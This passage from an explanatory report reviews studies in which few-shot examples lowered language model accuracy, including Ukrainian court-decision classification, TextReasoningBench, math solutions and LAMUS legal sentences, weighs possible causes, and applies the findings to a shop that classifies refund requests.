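The few-shot prompt for outcomes showed three examples from the less common classes, so the model apparently saw no example of "granted". The table gives the accuracy for both tasks:

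| Model | Outcome, no examples | Outcome, three examples | Case type, no examples | Case type, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0% | 83.2% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 67.8% | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Nova Pro | 92.3% | 92.7% | 98.2% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91.6% | 85.3% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.2% | 91.9% | 98.9% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 96.0% |
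| Qwen3 32B | 86.8% | 89.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

With added examples, four models got worse at naming the outcome and three got better. The examples had hardly any effect on a third task, listing the laws that a decision cites. Always answering "granted" would score 84.2% on outcomes, higher than three of the models scored with examples.

Ovcharov tested whether three examples of rare outcomes had made those outcomes seem common. He gave the two models with the largest losses five examples in roughly the real proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". The results were no better, with Qwen3 235B scoring 67.4% and Nemotron 80.2%. He concluded that the choice of examples did not cause the losses and that examples in Ukrainian interfere with the models. He thinks Ukrainian has so many word forms that a few examples draw a model's attention to the wrong ones.

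The result from the second set of examples counts against the simplest version of the suspicion, that having four "granted" examples out of five merely pushed the model towards "granted". If that were all that happened, its accuracy should not have fallen below 84.2%.

But this set had its own gap, because it left out "left without consideration" and "closed", which together apply to 28 of the 273 decisions. Without examples, each model had labelled 25 of those 28 correctly. Losing all 25 would lower accuracy by 9.2 points. That could account for more than half of Nemotron's 15.8-point loss, but only about a third of Qwen's 26.4-point loss. Qwen must also have mislabelled at least 33 more "granted" decisions than before, even though most of its examples had that label.

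The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the choice of examples as the cause. It compared one set of three examples with one set of five, and neither set included every outcome. Reif and Schwartz found large differences between sets of eight examples for the same task, so a fair test would need several random sets that each cover all the outcomes.

The evidence that the Ukrainian language caused the decline is even weaker. Three models improved on the same task with Ukrainian examples, including Qwen3 32B, which splits Ukrainian words into the same tokens as Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 235B itself improved on case types. Running the task in another language would be the most direct test, but Ovcharov didn't do this.

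He tried three versions of the instructions with Qwen3 235B. The original Ukrainian version scored 49.1%, and both an English version and a longer Ukrainian one scored 60.1%. He took the improvement with English as a sign that the problem is partly in reading Ukrainian, but the longer Ukrainian instructions helped just as much. He also doesn't explain why the original prompt scored 49.1% here and 67.8% in the main experiment. He doesn't report how many answers were unreadable, which could explain such a difference.

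The study also shows that the same example can take more tokens with one model than with another. A 1,000-word decision takes about 2,434 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick and 3,902 with the Qwen models, and a prompt that includes such texts uses those tokens with every request.

### Strong and weak models

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared prompts with no examples and with four, using GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. The table gives the change in F1 in percentage points:

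| Task | Labels | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Types of question | 6 | +0.8 | +1.1 | −3.5 | +10.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +2.2 |
| Irony in tweets | 2 | +0.8 | +3.2 | +16.6 | +12.1 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | 2 | +1.0 | +2.9 | +10.3 | +10.1 |

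GPT-5.2 gained a little in every case, while Qwen3-8B gained about 10 points or more in half of them. The smaller model had more room to improve. When it answered directly without examples, it was right about sarcasm only 32.1% of the time, which is worse than chance, so it must have given one label far too often. Four examples raised its accuracy to 43.9%, though part of that gain could come from a shift in its threshold for calling text sarcastic.

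Adding examples made Qwen3-8B worse only on the task with six labels, where four examples must leave out at least two labels. With step-by-step reasoning, however, four examples raised the score on that task by 10 points. Missing labels may do less harm if a model's reasoning covers all the options before it answers.

A model that scores well without examples can still get worse when they are added. Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored above 90% without examples in the studies of court decisions and news topics, and adding them lowered their scores by far more than it raised GPT-5.2's. The examples and scoring also differed, so it's hard to say how much of this was due to the models.

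For mathematics, Pushkin and colleagues argued in August 2026 that worked solutions become a distraction as models get better at reasoning. They tested three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some prompts used solutions written by people, and others used correct solutions that the model itself had written for other problems. The table gives the best accuracy with 1 to 16 examples:

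| Model | No examples | Solutions by people | Model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 74.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Mathstral, a model trained specifically for mathematics, lost almost ten points when its prompt included example solutions written by people. Llama, a general-purpose model, gained 13 points. But adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised Llama to 81.4%, so it didn't need the examples to get this improvement.

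The evidence for a general trend is weak. The paper reports 83.4% as Qwen's best score with human-written solutions, but its results include 87.6%, only one point below the score without examples. Only one specialised model had a large loss.

### Why correct examples can do harm

Qiu and colleagues separate an example's correctness from its usefulness, which they define as

usefulness = error rate without the example − error rate with it

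A correct example can have a negative value. The value also depends on the other examples in the prompt and on the inputs that the model has to handle. The table sets out four possible reasons for harm, with a change to the prompt that should help if the reason is right:

| Possible reason | Change that should help |
|---|---|
| The examples give a false impression of how common each label is | Use the real shares, or move the cut-off |
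| The examples' inputs differ from the real inputs | Take the examples from real inputs |
| The model copies wording or style instead of the rule | Vary the wording, or use the model's own style |
| The additional text distracts the model | Shorten the prompt, whatever it contains |

Majority-label bias makes the first reason plausible for many prompts. But the bias can't fully explain the Ukrainian result, because choosing examples with the real shares of "granted" and "denied" didn't help, and accuracy fell below what always answering "granted" would achieve.

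Qiu and colleagues found large losses with negated film reviews, but neutral facts did much less harm, so distraction by additional text doesn't explain those losses. Mathstral's accuracy also barely changed with sixteen of its own solutions in the prompt, which is further evidence against that explanation. Length may matter more for very small models with very long prompts. Llama-3.2-3B began to assign several categories to single software requirements, and its results got much worse beyond 80 examples.

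The film reviews fit the second reason better. Tests on reviews negated in the same way suggest that the models could understand them. The harm came from using negated reviews as examples for ordinary ones. The problem also occurs without negation. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant numbers to example mathematics problems, such as the weight of some marbles when the question asked how many there were. The solutions and answers remained correct, but the examples became less useful, especially for smaller models and harder problems.

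A mismatch between inputs can't explain Mathstral's loss, because the examples and the test problems came from the same collection. The style of the solutions did differ, and the loss almost disappeared when the examples used the model's own solutions, which supports the third reason. But the comparison is imperfect because the researchers kept only problems the model had solved, which may have been easier.

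The second and third reasons can also apply together, for example if a model copies the reversal from negated reviews. This is a reason for the shop to use near misses from its own inbox rather than invented ones. "I would by no means describe this as a request for a refund" is a correct negative example, but it may teach the model about phrasing that customers never use.

### When a definition can replace negative examples

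If examples carry these risks, the shop could try to describe the boundary instead. Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026), in *LAMUS*, had models sort sentences from Texas criminal cases into six categories, such as facts, legal rules and conclusions. Both prompts in the table defined every category, and the second also included labelled sentences:

| Model | Definitions only | Definitions and examples |
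|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.4% | 45.8% |
| SaulLM-54B | 67.4% | 64.8% |
| law-LLM | 60.1% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| SaulLM-7B | 52.1% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Examples lowered accuracy for five of the six models. Gemini scored below the 17% expected from random guessing, and its score was the same with both prompts. This suggests that its answers were unreadable, and the researchers attribute the low score partly to parsing.

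The examples here also had a gap, because they came in groups of five sentences, supposedly one per category, but there were six categories. If the missing category was "Other", the effect might resemble that of a shop prompt that never shows "none". The result therefore shows that definitions alone can beat definitions with a flawed set of examples, but not that they beat definitions with a complete set. In the audit of political texts by Mishra and colleagues, adding similar examples to written definitions usually improved the results.

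A definition is most likely to be enough when the shop can state the exclusion in familiar words, such as "Requests for a replacement do not count", and the model reliably follows it. In experiments by Slobodkin and colleagues, an instruction to decline unanswerable questions worked better than a single unanswerable example. Small models are less certain to follow a written exclusion, since Halterman and Keith found that some of them ignored it.

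Examples are still useful when a rule is hard to put into words. Staff at a shop may know from experience that "Three weeks now. I've had enough, sort this out" usually comes from someone who wants a refund, without being able to say which features of the message matter.

To find out which exclusions need examples, the shop can first test a prompt that has only the written rules and positive examples. It could run the prompt on 50 replacement requests, 50 questions about whether a refund is possible and 50 real refund requests. If the model handles the replacement requests well but labels many of the questions as refund requests, the shop needs negative examples only for the questions. After adding them, it should retest the real refund requests too, especially those phrased as questions.
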